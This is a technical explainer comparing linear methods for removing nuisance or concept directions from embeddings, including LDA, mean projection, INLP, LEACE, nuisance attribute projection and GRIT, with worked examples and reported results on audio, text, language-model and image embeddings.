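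The filters also varied more across datasets, because each dataset had different noise. A nuisance direction could be unstable for the same reason. Fitting LDA to reverberation in speech can give a different w than fitting it in music, because the clips vary differently, even if reverberation shifts both sets by the same δ.

Brain researchers still convert filters to patterns. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers of magnetic brain recordings before comparing regions, because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources with no relevant signal. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also distinguishes filters from patterns for directions that represent concepts inside neural networks, and notes that with two classes the pattern is the difference between their means.

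### Reading truth and changing it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used both directions for different purposes. They gave LLaMA-2 language models simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and recorded the models' internal activations. The two classes were true and false statements, so δ was the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones.

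They used Σ⁻¹δ, which they point out is the same as LDA, to classify new statements from the same dataset as the training data. For statements from other datasets they used plain δ, since Σ describes only how the training statements vary and a correction based on it may not suit other data. They also used plain δ to change the model's behavior. They argue that when the directions for truth and some other feature are not at right angles, a classifier tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. The tilt helps the classifier tell true statements from false ones, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth.

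Marks and Tegmark tested this by intervening in the model. The prompt contained statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each labelled true or false except the last, which the model had to label. They added a direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how much the model's answer changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

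With directions fitted to the statements about cities, the scores were:

| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression weights | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression weights | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four training sets of true and false statements and both models, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its advantage was large in the smaller model and often slight in the larger one.

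The experiment is close to the reverse of projecting out w. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe output as the average true statement. For a probe with weights w, the scaled vector is w(w·δ)/‖w‖². This is exactly the part of δ that orthogonal projection removes, so adding it to the average false statement falls short of the average true one by δ', the same residual shift as before. The shortfall doesn't change the probe's output, because δ' is orthogonal to w, but it can still affect the rest of the model.

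This is not a direct test of LDA, for two reasons. The comparison used logistic regression, whose weights are proportional to the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data, but not in general. Marks and Tegmark also added directions to change an answer, whereas nuisance removal deletes a direction so that the answer no longer depends on the nuisance variable.

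EleutherAI's *diff in means* offers a theoretical explanation of their result: editing along δ is optimal in the worst case. We don't know which weights v the rest of the model uses to read truth, but if they give true statements a higher average score than false ones, then v·δ is positive and adding δ raises the score. If we instead add a direction that is not a positive multiple of δ, such as w, the score stays the same or falls for some v that also score true statements higher on average.

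## Which correction makes the two classes linearly indistinguishable?

Any linear edit that maps the mean shift δ to zero makes the two classes linearly indistinguishable, because the class means are then equal. Mean projection and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) both do this in a single step, but LEACE changes the embeddings less. The older iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes one classifier direction after another and usually deletes many more dimensions than necessary.

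### Mean projection

Mean projection is the simplest of the three. It averages each class, subtracts the averages to get δ, and removes every embedding's component along δ:

x' = x − δ (δ·(x − μ))/‖δ‖²,

where μ is the mean of all the embeddings. If x moves by δ, the fraction rises by exactly 1, so the formula subtracts one more δ and x' stays the same.

Subtracting μ inside the bracket adds the same constant to every embedding, so it doesn't affect whether the class means are equal. It keeps the overall mean unchanged, which matters for a frozen classifier. Without it, the average score can move away from the threshold. The cello clip's score, for example, rose from 1 to 1.4.

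In the running example, Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], δ = (1, 0) and μ = (0.5, 0), and the classes are equally common. Mean projection sets the first coordinate of every embedding to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The bright clip at (1.2, 1.3) and its reverberant version at (2.2, 1.3) both become (0.5, 1.3). No probe can distinguish the two clips after this, but a task classifier also loses any information that was in the first coordinate.

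### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to remove gender and other attributes from text embeddings. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its weights until no such classifier does better than always choosing the most common class.

With LDA as the classifier, one round of INLP is the same as projecting out w, so more rounds are usually needed. With two classes, each round removes one direction, and the class means become equal only when δ is a weighted sum of the removed directions. This can take many rounds because the classifier weights can point well away from δ.

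Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the embeddings of the 7,500 words that leaned most toward "he", the 7,500 that leaned most toward "she", and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly at the start, and its accuracy fell to 49.3% by the end.

Mean projection does about as well with far fewer deletions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed it as a replacement for INLP and repeated the gender experiments with both methods:

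| Measurement | Mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two classes | 50.6% (1 direction) | 50.5% (14 rounds) |
| Linear accuracy, three classes | 34.1% (2 directions) | 34.9% (12 rounds) |
| Accuracy of a small neural network, two classes | 81.6% (1 direction) | 85.0% (35 rounds) |
| Changes among 120 nearest neighbors of random words | 8 | 43 |

Guessing would score 50% with two classes and 33.3% with three. Three classes need two directions because their means can differ along two. The small neural network could still recover gender after either edit, since both methods target only linear classifiers.

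INLP looked better than mean projection on some tests. On SimLex-999, which measures how well similarities between word embeddings agree with human judgments, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP but only to 0.385 after mean projection. One could take this as a sign that INLP removed some subtler trace of gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted random directions to test whether INLP's gain came from having fewer dimensions. Mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave an average of 0.478, nearly as high as INLP. Even 35 random deletions with no attempt to remove gender gave 0.447, achieving about two thirds of INLP's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions. A claim that INLP improved an audio classifier needs the same control.

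Mean projection did not work best on every task. In predicting people's professions from BERT embeddings of their biographies, INLP with 300 classifiers reduced the gender gap in accuracy by 64%, compared with 52% for mean projection.

Outliers are another problem, because a few extreme embeddings can pull a class mean away from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also describe a version that uses a high-dimensional median, and prove that it is close to optimal in the worst case. They didn't test it, because computing that median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

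### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

In the running example, mean projection discards the whole first coordinate, including the part unrelated to reverberation. But brightness affects both coordinates, so we could use the second to estimate roughly what the first should have been. LEACE uses such correlations. Belrose and colleagues derived it as the linear edit that equalizes the class means while minimizing the average squared distance between x and x'.

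The algorithm works as follows:

1. Whiten the embeddings. Subtract μ and multiply by W = T^(−1/2), where T is the total covariance. Every direction now has variance 1, and the mean shift has become Wδ.
2. Find each whitened embedding's component along Wδ.
3. Unwhiten that component by multiplying it by W⁻¹, and subtract the result from the original x.

With two classes, these steps reduce to a short formula. The component in step 2 is

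Wδ × [(Wδ)·W(x − μ)] / ‖Wδ‖².

Because W is symmetric and W² = T⁻¹, the expression in square brackets equals δᵀT⁻¹(x − μ), and ‖Wδ‖² equals δᵀT⁻¹δ. Step 3 turns the leading Wδ back into δ. The edit is therefore

x' = x − δ (δᵀT⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀT⁻¹δ).

T⁻¹δ is a multiple of the LDA direction w, as Fisher's regression result implies, and the multiple cancels between the top and the bottom. This leaves

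x' = x − δ (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ).

LEACE is an oblique projection, since it measures a component along the LDA direction, as w·(x − μ), and subtracts it along the mean shift, δ. In the terms that Haufe and colleagues use for brain recordings, w is the filter and δ is the pattern. Someone who has already fitted LDA has w, δ and μ, so switching to LEACE only requires changing the last line of the recipe.

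To see why w is the right measurement, suppose an edit subtracts δ multiplied by a·(x − μ), for some vector a. It cancels the shift only if a·δ = 1. Its mean squared size is ‖δ‖² times the variance of a·x, so the best a minimizes this variance subject to a·δ = 1. This is equivalent to maximizing Fisher's ratio, and the solution is a = w/(w·δ). Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that no linear edit of any form can equalize the means with a smaller mean squared change.

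In the running example, w is proportional to (1, −0.8) and w·δ = 1. The formula replaces the first coordinate with 0.5 + 0.8x₂, its expected value given the second coordinate x₂, averaged over original and reverberant clips. The bright clip and its reverberant version both move to (1.54, 1.3), so the edited embedding still has a high first coordinate, as expected for a bright sound.

### How large the edits are

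The table compares the methods in the running example. All of them subtract μ before measuring the component.

| Edit | Mean squared edit | Mean shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 1.25 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0.61 | 0 |
| Projecting out w | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Mean projection removes all the variance of the first coordinate, which is 1.25, with 1 from within each class and 0.25 from the gap between the classes. LEACE makes a smaller edit, 0.61 in total, because its measurement cancels the noise from brightness and so reduces the variance within each class to 0.36. Projecting out w makes the smallest edit, but only because it doesn't equalize the class means.

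With more dimensions, mean projection's edit can be up to 2,500 times as large as LEACE's if the total variance along one axis is 10,000 times that along another. As before, this worst case occurs only when δ combines the two axes in specific proportions.

The two methods are identical when δ lies along a principal axis of the embeddings, because w then points along δ too. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a special case for steering, which means editing a generative model's internal activations to control its output. Steering usually erases a concept by projecting out the difference between two class means, which the paper shows is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

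That condition requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated, so scaling each one to variance 1 is not enough. In the running example, both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, but their correlation of 0.8 doubles the size of mean projection's edit.

### When the choice matters

Mean projection and LEACE discard the same direction, δ. Both map two embeddings to the same point exactly when the embeddings differ by a multiple of δ, so the two methods keep the same information but represent it differently. In the running example, mean projection returns (0.5, x₂) and LEACE returns (0.5 + 0.8x₂, x₂), both of which depend only on x₂.

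Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that any two projections discarding the same directions lead to identical predictions from a linear classifier refitted without regularization, provided that the training loss has a single minimum. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited embeddings, so the classifier can adjust its weights to undo the difference. Their method, SPLINCE, also discards δ but chooses the rest of the projection to preserve information relevant to a given task.

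Holsteg and colleagues also identify two cases where the choice usually matters. One is regularization, which most logistic regression software applies by default. In the running example, LEACE spreads the information in x₂ over both coordinates, so a classifier can produce the same scores with smaller weights. The penalty on the squared weights is 39% lower than after mean projection, so the same regularization setting restricts the classifier less.

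The other case is a frozen classifier, such as one that uses only the first coordinate, with weights (1, 0). After mean projection, it gives every clip a score of 0.5, which makes it useless. After LEACE, it gives a score of 0.5 + 0.8x₂, and within each class this score still has a correlation of 0.8 with the original.

Both methods subtract a multiple of δ, so if a frozen classifier was already insensitive to the shift (v·δ = 0), its score v·x doesn't change for any clip. Projecting out w can change the scores of such a classifier, and it made the one that used only the second coordinate sensitive to reverberation.

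The choice of correction can also affect methods based on distances, such as clustering and nearest-neighbor search. In the running example, every distance after LEACE is 1.28 times the distance after mean projection, so each clip has the same nearest neighbors either way. With more dimensions, the ratio varies from pair to pair, so the neighbors can differ.

Frozen language models provide some evidence that the smaller edit is less harmful. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech at every layer of several models and measured how much worse they then predicted text. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal method equivalent to mean projection when there are two classes. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal method, which is worse than the 2.90 that guessing from token frequencies would give. LEACE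 did less damage in all seven models, while deleting random directions had little effect. Some damage was inevitable because predicting the next word depends on part of speech.

In a narrower test, Holsteg and colleagues removed gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. LEACE and the orthogonal method both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, but the factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE and to 5.9 after the orthogonal method.

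Unlike orthogonal projections, LEACE can increase an embedding's distance from the mean, by a factor of up to 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. That maximum is 1.28 in the running example, but it would be about 57 if the angle were 89 degrees. In early experiments by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE made the activations at some layers grow until the model returned errors. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection. Any weighted average of the two still sends δ to zero, so the means stay equal.

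### Where to center the edit

LEACE moves both class means to μ. This is the smallest edit overall, but it may not suit a frozen classifier trained only on original clips. With ten strengths of reverberation for each original, μ lies 10/11 of the way from the mean of the originals to the mean of the reverberant clips, so the classifier's average input for an original would be almost the same as for a reverberant clip before the edit.

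Replacing μ with μ₀, the mean of the originals, solves this by centering both classes at the mean the classifier was fitted for. The classes remain linearly indistinguishable because the change adds the same constant to every embedding. In the running example with equal classes, it raises the mean squared edit from 0.61 to 0.86. If the classifier is refitted with its own offset, the choice of center doesn't matter, because the offset can absorb the constant.

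### Results on text embeddings

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same kind of biographies used in the INLP comparison. They removed gender from BERT embeddings and measured how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. They also measured the gender gap, which is the root mean square across professions of the difference between how often the classifier is correct for women and for men.

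| Embeddings and classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, before refitting the classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Refitting the profession classifier recovered some of the accuracy but also restored most of the gap. This is consistent with the theorem about equal means, which concerns all the biographies pooled. Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out that gender could still be readable within a single profession, such as nursing, even if it is unreadable in the whole dataset. A refitted classifier could pick up such differences. The same could happen with audio if reverberation shifts cello clips and guitar clips in different directions.

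LEACE can also help when there is no classifier. In collections of documents from several sources or in several languages, embeddings often cluster by source instead of by topic. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) labelled each document in such collections with its source or language, fitted LEACE to remove that label, and tested ten embedding models before and after.

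Some of the gains were very large. In one test, the task was to match a German or Italian summary of a Swiss court decision to the summary of the same case in the other language. With the E5-large model, the correct summary came first 17.5% of the time before the edit and 82.6% afterward. In another test, which clustered congressional bills together with newspaper articles, the edit made the clusters match the topics better for all ten models. For the small model MiniLM, cluster purity, which measures how close each cluster comes to containing a single topic, rose from 0.35 to 0.51.

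The gains varied. When E5-small clustered executive orders with newspaper articles, purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290. Removing the source also didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. Across the document-matching tests, improvement was greater when the largest principal axis held more of the total variance (a correlation of 0.79). This makes sense if the source or language dominated that axis, because it would then also have dominated the distances between documents.

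Fan and colleagues also tested whether an edit fitted to one collection would harm other uses of the embeddings. They applied it to unrelated legal and news benchmarks and found no overall loss. Removing principal components instead gave less consistent gains and considerably hurt performance on those benchmarks. This comparison doesn't show whether LEACE works better than mean projection, which also removes the difference between the class means.

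### If the label is known when the edit is applied

LEACE uses class labels only while it is being fitted. Afterward, it can edit a recording without anyone knowing whether the recording is reverberant. But sometimes the label is available, for example when a hospital knows which scanner made an image. Oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI describes in a separate post, uses the label to make a smaller edit:

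x' = x + (π₁ − z)δ,

where z is 0 for an original and 1 for a transformed clip, and π₁ is the proportion of transformed clips. If the classes are equally common, this adds δ/2 to every original and subtracts δ/2 from every transformed clip.

Oracle LEACE gives both classes the same mean without losing a dimension. Mean projection or LEACE would make a dry viola and a dry cello identical if they differed only along δ. Oracle LEACE moves both by the same amount, which preserves the difference between them. In the running example, its mean squared edit is 0.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

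Oracle LEACE subtracts (z − π₁)δ, and LEACE subtracts the same expression with z − π₁ estimated from the embedding. The estimate, (w·(x − μ))/(w·δ), has the correct average in each class but varies from clip to clip. In the running example, this variation raises the mean squared edit by 0.36, from 0.25 for oracle LEACE to 0.61 for LEACE.

For a frozen classifier trained on originals, one could instead subtract δ from the transformed clips and leave the originals alone. This also equalizes the means. The average edit is larger, 0.5 in the running example, but the classifier's results on original clips don't change.

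An edit that uses the label can write the label into the embeddings. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for half of the originals and three quarters of the transformed clips. The mean shift is 0.25, and if the classes are the same size, the best classifier using this coordinate is 62.5% accurate. Oracle LEACE moves the originals from 0 and 1 to 0.125 and 1.125, and the transformed clips to −0.125 and 0.875. The means are now equal, so no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess. But each of the four values now belongs to only one class, so a nonlinear classifier can identify every clip correctly.

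EleutherAI observed this kind of failure in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data were often better at recovering the label than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add information about the label in this way, because it applies the same function to every embedding regardless of class. EleutherAI therefore recommends LEACE for training deep networks on the edited embeddings, and suggests that Oracle LEACE is most useful inside a frozen model, which can't learn to exploit the traces the edit leaves.

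## Which transformations does LDA miss, and do matched pairs reveal them?

LDA misses any transformation that moves individual embeddings without moving their mean, and it captures little of a transformation that moves different clips in very different directions. Matched pairs, which contain the same clip before and after the transformation, reveal both kinds of movement because displacement is measured separately for each pair. But the size of a displacement doesn't show whether it harms the task, so choosing which directions to remove still requires other evidence.

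### Displacements that the mean shift misses

A single direction fully describes a transformation only if all the displacements lie along it. To find that direction, LDA also needs the average displacement, δ, to be nonzero. Because LDA uses one Σ for both classes, it assumes that the embeddings have the same covariance before and after the transformation.

All of these conditions hold if the transformation shifts every clip's embedding by the same vector δ. Mean projection or LEACE then makes each clip's embedding identical to that of its transformed version, so the embeddings contain no information about the transformation.

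Suppose that half the clips move by +a and half by −a. This could happen in an experiment with two microphones, A and B, if the transformation makes every clip from A sound as if it came from B, and vice versa. The original and transformed groups then each contain equal numbers of "A" and "B" sounds. The displacements cancel, δ is zero, and LDA has no signal to use. In a real sample δ is never exactly zero, so the software still returns a direction, but chance determines it. The experimenter could fix this by labelling each clip by its microphone instead of by whether it is an original, because the two class means would then differ by a.

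The mean shift can also be nonzero but much smaller than the individual displacements. Suppose each clip moves one unit along one of 100 perpendicular directions, with equal numbers of clips moving in each direction. The average displacement δ has a component of 1/100 along each direction, so its length is 1/10. Each clip's displacement has a component of 1/10 along δ. Mean projection therefore removes (1/10)² = 1% of each clip's squared displacement, and the clip still moves 99.5% as far as before.

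The class means are now equal, so the edited embeddings are linearly guarded. However, the transformation still changes the scores of a frozen classifier whose weights lie along one of the 100 directions. Before the edit, it changed the score by 1 for one clip in a hundred and by 0 for the rest. After the edit, it changes the score by 0.99 for that clip and by −0.01 for each of the others. Equal class means guarantee only that these changes average to zero.

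### Several strengths and curved paths

Pooling several strengths of a transformation can turn w when the displacements don't all lie on one line.

Suppose that the originals have variance 1 in every direction, so that w would normally be parallel to δ. Weak reverberation moves every clip by (4, 0), and strong reverberation moves it by (4, 4). With equal numbers of both, δ = (4, 2). The second coordinate now depends on the strength, which adds 4 to its variance within the transformed class. If the two classes get equal weight, this adds 2 to its variance in Σ, so

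Σ = [[1, 0], [0, 3]],

and w is proportional to (1, 1/6). The bend has turned w 17 degrees away from δ, and projecting out w leaves 29% of the mean shift's length.

Projecting out δ equalizes the means, but each clip still moves by 1.79 units. The weak displacement becomes (0.8, −1.6), and the strong one becomes (−0.8, 1.6), which is in the opposite direction.

Deng and colleagues found that the continuous paths of individual audio clips were roughly linear, but their directions differed from clip to clip. Pooling clips can therefore cause problems even when each clip's path is straight.

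### Changes in covariance

A transformation can also leave the mean in place and change only the covariance. Suppose it moves every embedding halfway toward the mean of the originals. The average displacement is zero, so LDA again has no signal, even though clips far from the mean move a long way. Every standard deviation halves, so a frozen classifier that labels only unusually high scores as "cello" could miss most cellos.

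No projection would repair this. One would have to double each transformed embedding's distance from the mean, which requires knowing which clips are transformed.

### What pairs add

Let d be the displacement of one clip, and write it as d = δ + e, where e is that clip's departure from the average. Multiplying d by its own transpose gives

ddᵀ = δδᵀ + δeᵀ + eδᵀ + eeᵀ.

The two middle terms average to zero over the clips because e does. Writing E for that average, we get

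M = E[ddᵀ] = δδᵀ + Cov(d).

The matrix M is the second moment of the displacements. For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the mean squared displacement along u. The trace of M is the total mean squared displacement, which equals ‖δ‖² plus the total variance of the displacements.

Two unmatched groups are enough to estimate δδᵀ, but estimating Cov(d) requires matched pairs. Suppose half of the embeddings are at −1 and half are at +1. One transformation leaves every embedding in place, and another swaps the two values. Both produce the same transformed group, so no method that ignores the pairing can tell them apart. Matched pairs distinguish them because the displacement has variance 0 under the first transformation and 4 under the second.

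The table applies the identity to the earlier cases. Here Σ₀ is the covariance of the originals.

| How the clips move | Part of M from δδᵀ | Part of M from Cov(d) | Directions that contain all the displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by the same vector δ | δδᵀ | 0 | 1 |
| Half by +a and half by −a | 0 | aaᵀ | 1 |
| Equally along 100 perpendicular directions | 1% of the total | 99% of the total | 100 |
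| Halfway toward the mean | 0 | Σ₀/4 | Every direction in which the originals vary |

Cov(d) does affect LDA, but in an unhelpful way. If the displacements are independent of the content, the transformed class has covariance Σ₀ + Cov(d). LDA treats the extra variance as noise and gives less weight to the directions that contain it. This is why the bend turned w toward the first coordinate, where every clip moved by the same amount, and away from the second, where the clips moved by different amounts.

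A pair-based method can instead take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Projecting these out removes more mean squared displacement than projecting out any other set of the same number of directions. In the ±a case, the leading eigenvector points along a, so projecting it out removes the displacement that LDA couldn't detect.

Matched pairs can be misleading, however, when a transformation moves each clip's embedding halfway toward the mean. M is then proportional to Σ₀, so its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the original clips differ most. Removing them would delete content, and the embeddings would still be just as compressed in the remaining directions.

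### Nuisance attribute projection

Nuisance attribute projection (NAP), the method from speaker recognition, finds its directions in much the same way. Karam and Campbell (2009), in *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, credit it to a 2005 paper by Solomonoff, Campbell and Boardman. The task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker, despite the nuisance of everything that makes one person sound different from call to call, especially the telephone and the line.

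Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, describe the steps. Each recording becomes a supervector, a very long vector made by joining the means of a statistical model fitted to the speech. The engineer then does the following:

1. Average the supervectors of all recordings by the same speaker. With enough recordings, the effects of the different channels mostly cancel.
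2. Subtract this average from each of the speaker's supervectors. What remains is mainly due to the channel.
3. Pool these remainders over all speakers and find their leading principal components.
4. Project those components out of every supervector.

NAP needs several recordings of each speaker, but no clean original. With two recordings per speaker, it finds the same directions we would get from the displacements. If the two recordings differ by d, they lie at +d/2 and −d/2 from their average, and the outer products of these offsets sum to ddᵀ/2. The factor of one half doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

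The method assumes that speaker and channel effects add, that the channel effects lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and that this subspace meets the speaker subspace only at the origin. Vesnicer and Mihelič argue that the effects add because a telephone line acts as a filter, and filtering becomes addition in the cepstral features from which they build supervectors. They defend the low-dimensional subspace by noting that speaker recognition would be impossible if a channel could turn one speaker into another. They also admit that nobody had yet given explicit evidence for the linear model. The filtering argument is much weaker for embeddings from a deep network, because the network applies many nonlinear operations after the filtering.

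They estimated the channel subspace from 4,551 recordings of 305 speakers, each recorded in at least eight sessions, and chose by experiment to remove 40 directions. With a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier in this field, the best equal error rate fell from 7.5% to 6.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects true speakers as often as it wrongly accepts impostors.

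Campbell and Karam (2010), in *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*, removed 64 directions using a weighted version of nuisance attribute projection (NAP) that gives more influence to recordings with more speech. Practitioners therefore found it worthwhile to remove dozens of directions even for a physical nuisance as specific as a telephone channel, whereas two-class LDA can return only one.

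### Removing a direction or penalizing it

Removing dozens of directions can do harm if the space is small. Karam and Campbell therefore tried adding a penalty to the SVM's training objective, equal to ξ/2 times the squared length of the part of the weight vector v that lies in the nuisance subspace. With ξ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as ξ grows without limit the method approaches NAP. Values in between have the same effect as multiplying each input's components along the nuisance directions by 1/√(1 + ξ). At ξ = 3, the components shrink by half.

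In one experiment, each recording was a vector of only 300 numbers and the nuisance subspace had 50 or 100 dimensions. Removing the nuisance subspace completely worked poorly, which Karam and Campbell attribute to the large share of the space it deleted. The penalty still helped, and it worked better when they penalized directions with large eigenvalues more heavily.

The size of the space can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty also outperformed NAP on supervectors of more than 19,000 numbers. The best version of NAP removed 64 directions from these supervectors, while the best penalty covered 256 and weighted each by its eigenvalue. A penalty lets the engineer include directions that may not be nuisances with little risk, since the classifier can still use one that turns out to predict the speaker well.

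### GRIT

*GRIT* (Geometric Robustness Invariant Training; Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) studies the same kind of projection for frozen pretrained embeddings. The method takes a set of invariant pairs as input. The two inputs in each pair share the content the task needs but differ in something it should ignore. Examples include an original clip and its reverberant version, or two photographs of one bird against different backgrounds.

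With n pairs, the procedure is:

1. Embed both members of each pair and subtract to get a displacement d.
2. Average ddᵀ over the pairs to estimate M. Bai and colleagues call this the pair covariance.
3. Find the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Project all r of them out of every embedding.
5. Train a classifier on the edited embeddings, and choose r by its performance on validation data.

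Step 2 doesn't subtract the mean displacement. Many pairs have no natural order, since either photograph of the bird could come first, so Bai and colleagues in effect count each displacement once as d and once as −d. The mean is then always zero. Standard software for principal component analysis does subtract the mean, which would delete δδᵀ from M. If every clip moved by the same vector, the method would then find nothing, even though this is the case that suits LDA best.

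### What GRIT assumes

GRIT assumes that the embedding space has a stable linear subspace S, meaning that the probability of each label, given the part of an embedding inside S, is the same in training and in use. The directions perpendicular to S form the unstable subspace U, whose relation to the labels may change. Unstable directions can still help predict labels in training, so removing them may lower accuracy on data like the training set.

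Bai and colleagues prove that the projection removes exactly the right directions if and only if r equals the dimension of U and M meets two conditions. First, displacements in U must be uncorrelated with displacements in S, where the correlation is computed without subtracting means. Second, the mean squared displacement must be larger along every direction in U than along any direction in S.

For example, suppose changing the background moves embeddings by a mean square of 4 along an unstable direction, while small differences in how the bird is cropped move them by a mean square of 1 along a stable direction. With r = 1, GRIT removes the background direction. If the cropping differences had a mean square of 5 instead, GRIT would remove the stable direction and keep the background direction.

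Individual pairs can therefore be imperfect as long as the errors don't dominate the average. For their main theorem, Bai and colleagues model each displacement as a clean part inside U plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. On average, the noise adds σ² to every eigenvalue of M, which leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged.

### Pair count, noise and coverage

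With a limited number of pairs, noise tilts the estimated directions away from the true ones. The theorem bounds the loss on new data when r is at least the dimension of U. The bound adds up four parts:

- the training-distribution loss of the best linear classifier that uses only stable directions
- a cost if the stable features themselves are distributed differently in use
- a cost for removing more directions than necessary
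- a cost for estimating the directions imperfectly.

Once n is at least D + log(1/η), the last part is at most a constant times

(√(σ²/g) + σ²/g) × √((D + log(1/η))/n).

Here D is the number of coordinates, η is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and g is the weakest clean signal, defined as the smallest mean squared clean displacement along any direction in U. The constant depends on the size of the classifier's weights and on how far the unstable features shift.

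The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Noise and coverage can matter much more. The first factor is 0.11 when the noise variance is 1% of the weakest signal and 2 when the two are equal, and offsetting that difference would take about 330 times as many pairs.

The value of g depends on which transformations the pairs cover. If the task requires ignoring both the background and a nearby object, ten thousand pairs that change only the background leave g at zero, and adding more of them would not help. A smaller collection that varies both could do better.

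The theorem describes how these quantities interact but doesn't predict a particular system's accuracy. It assumes unlimited labelled training data and very regular noise. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test called CueMNIST, in which the classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. Each image also had two color cues. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and both were reversed at test. The embeddings had 96 coordinates, two of which (after a random rotation) held the cues, so the correct value of r was 2.

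Increasing the number of pairs from 64 to 4,096 raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.0%, close to the 80.3% from removing the true cue directions. In a separate test with 256 pairs, the size of one cue's displacements was reduced while the other's stayed the same. Accuracy was 75.9% when the two cues had equal mean squared displacements and 3.4% when the weaker cue's was 1/64 of the other's.

### Why too low a rank fails

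If U has more than r dimensions, at least one unstable direction in U will remain whichever r directions GRIT removes. This isn't a problem if the classifier gives that direction no weight, but the projection doesn't prevent the classifier from using it.

If the classifier uses an unstable direction that survives the projection, it can fail on new data with the same stable features and labels, where each embedding has been moved along that direction until its score has the wrong sign. Bai and colleagues prove that the error rate can approach 100% this way, and that the loss can grow without limit. We can't foresee this failure from the training data, because the stable features haven't changed.

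On CueMNIST, accuracy fell to 0.02% when the pairs varied only one of the two cues. Ordinary noise determined the second direction that GRIT removed, and the classifier still relied on the cue that remained.

Two-class LDA finds only one direction (r = 1). Adding classes or repeating the fit would raise r, but LDA would still miss displacements that average to zero within every class.

### Results on frozen image embeddings

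Bai and colleagues tested GRIT on frozen 512-dimensional CLIP image embeddings. In ColoredMNIST-INV, the label indicates whether a digit is at least five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Color mismatches the label 10% or 20% of the time in training and 90% of the time at test. A classifier that relied only on color would score 10% at test, and one that ignored color could expect at most 75%. In Waterbirds-INV, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

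For comparison, they used the same pairs in a consistency penalty, which penalizes changes in the score within a pair by adding the average of (v·d)² to the training loss. The table gives accuracy with otherwise ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss.

| Dataset | Pairs | No use of pairs | Consistency penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST-INV | 256 | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
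| Waterbirds-INV, worst group | 240 | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |

GRIT also improved the average result with all seven other training methods tested. The gains were smaller for methods that already used group information. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, scored 79.8% on Waterbirds-INV without the pairs and 81.9% with GRIT. Someone who has background labels for every training image may therefore gain more from using them in training than from adding a projection to ordinary training.

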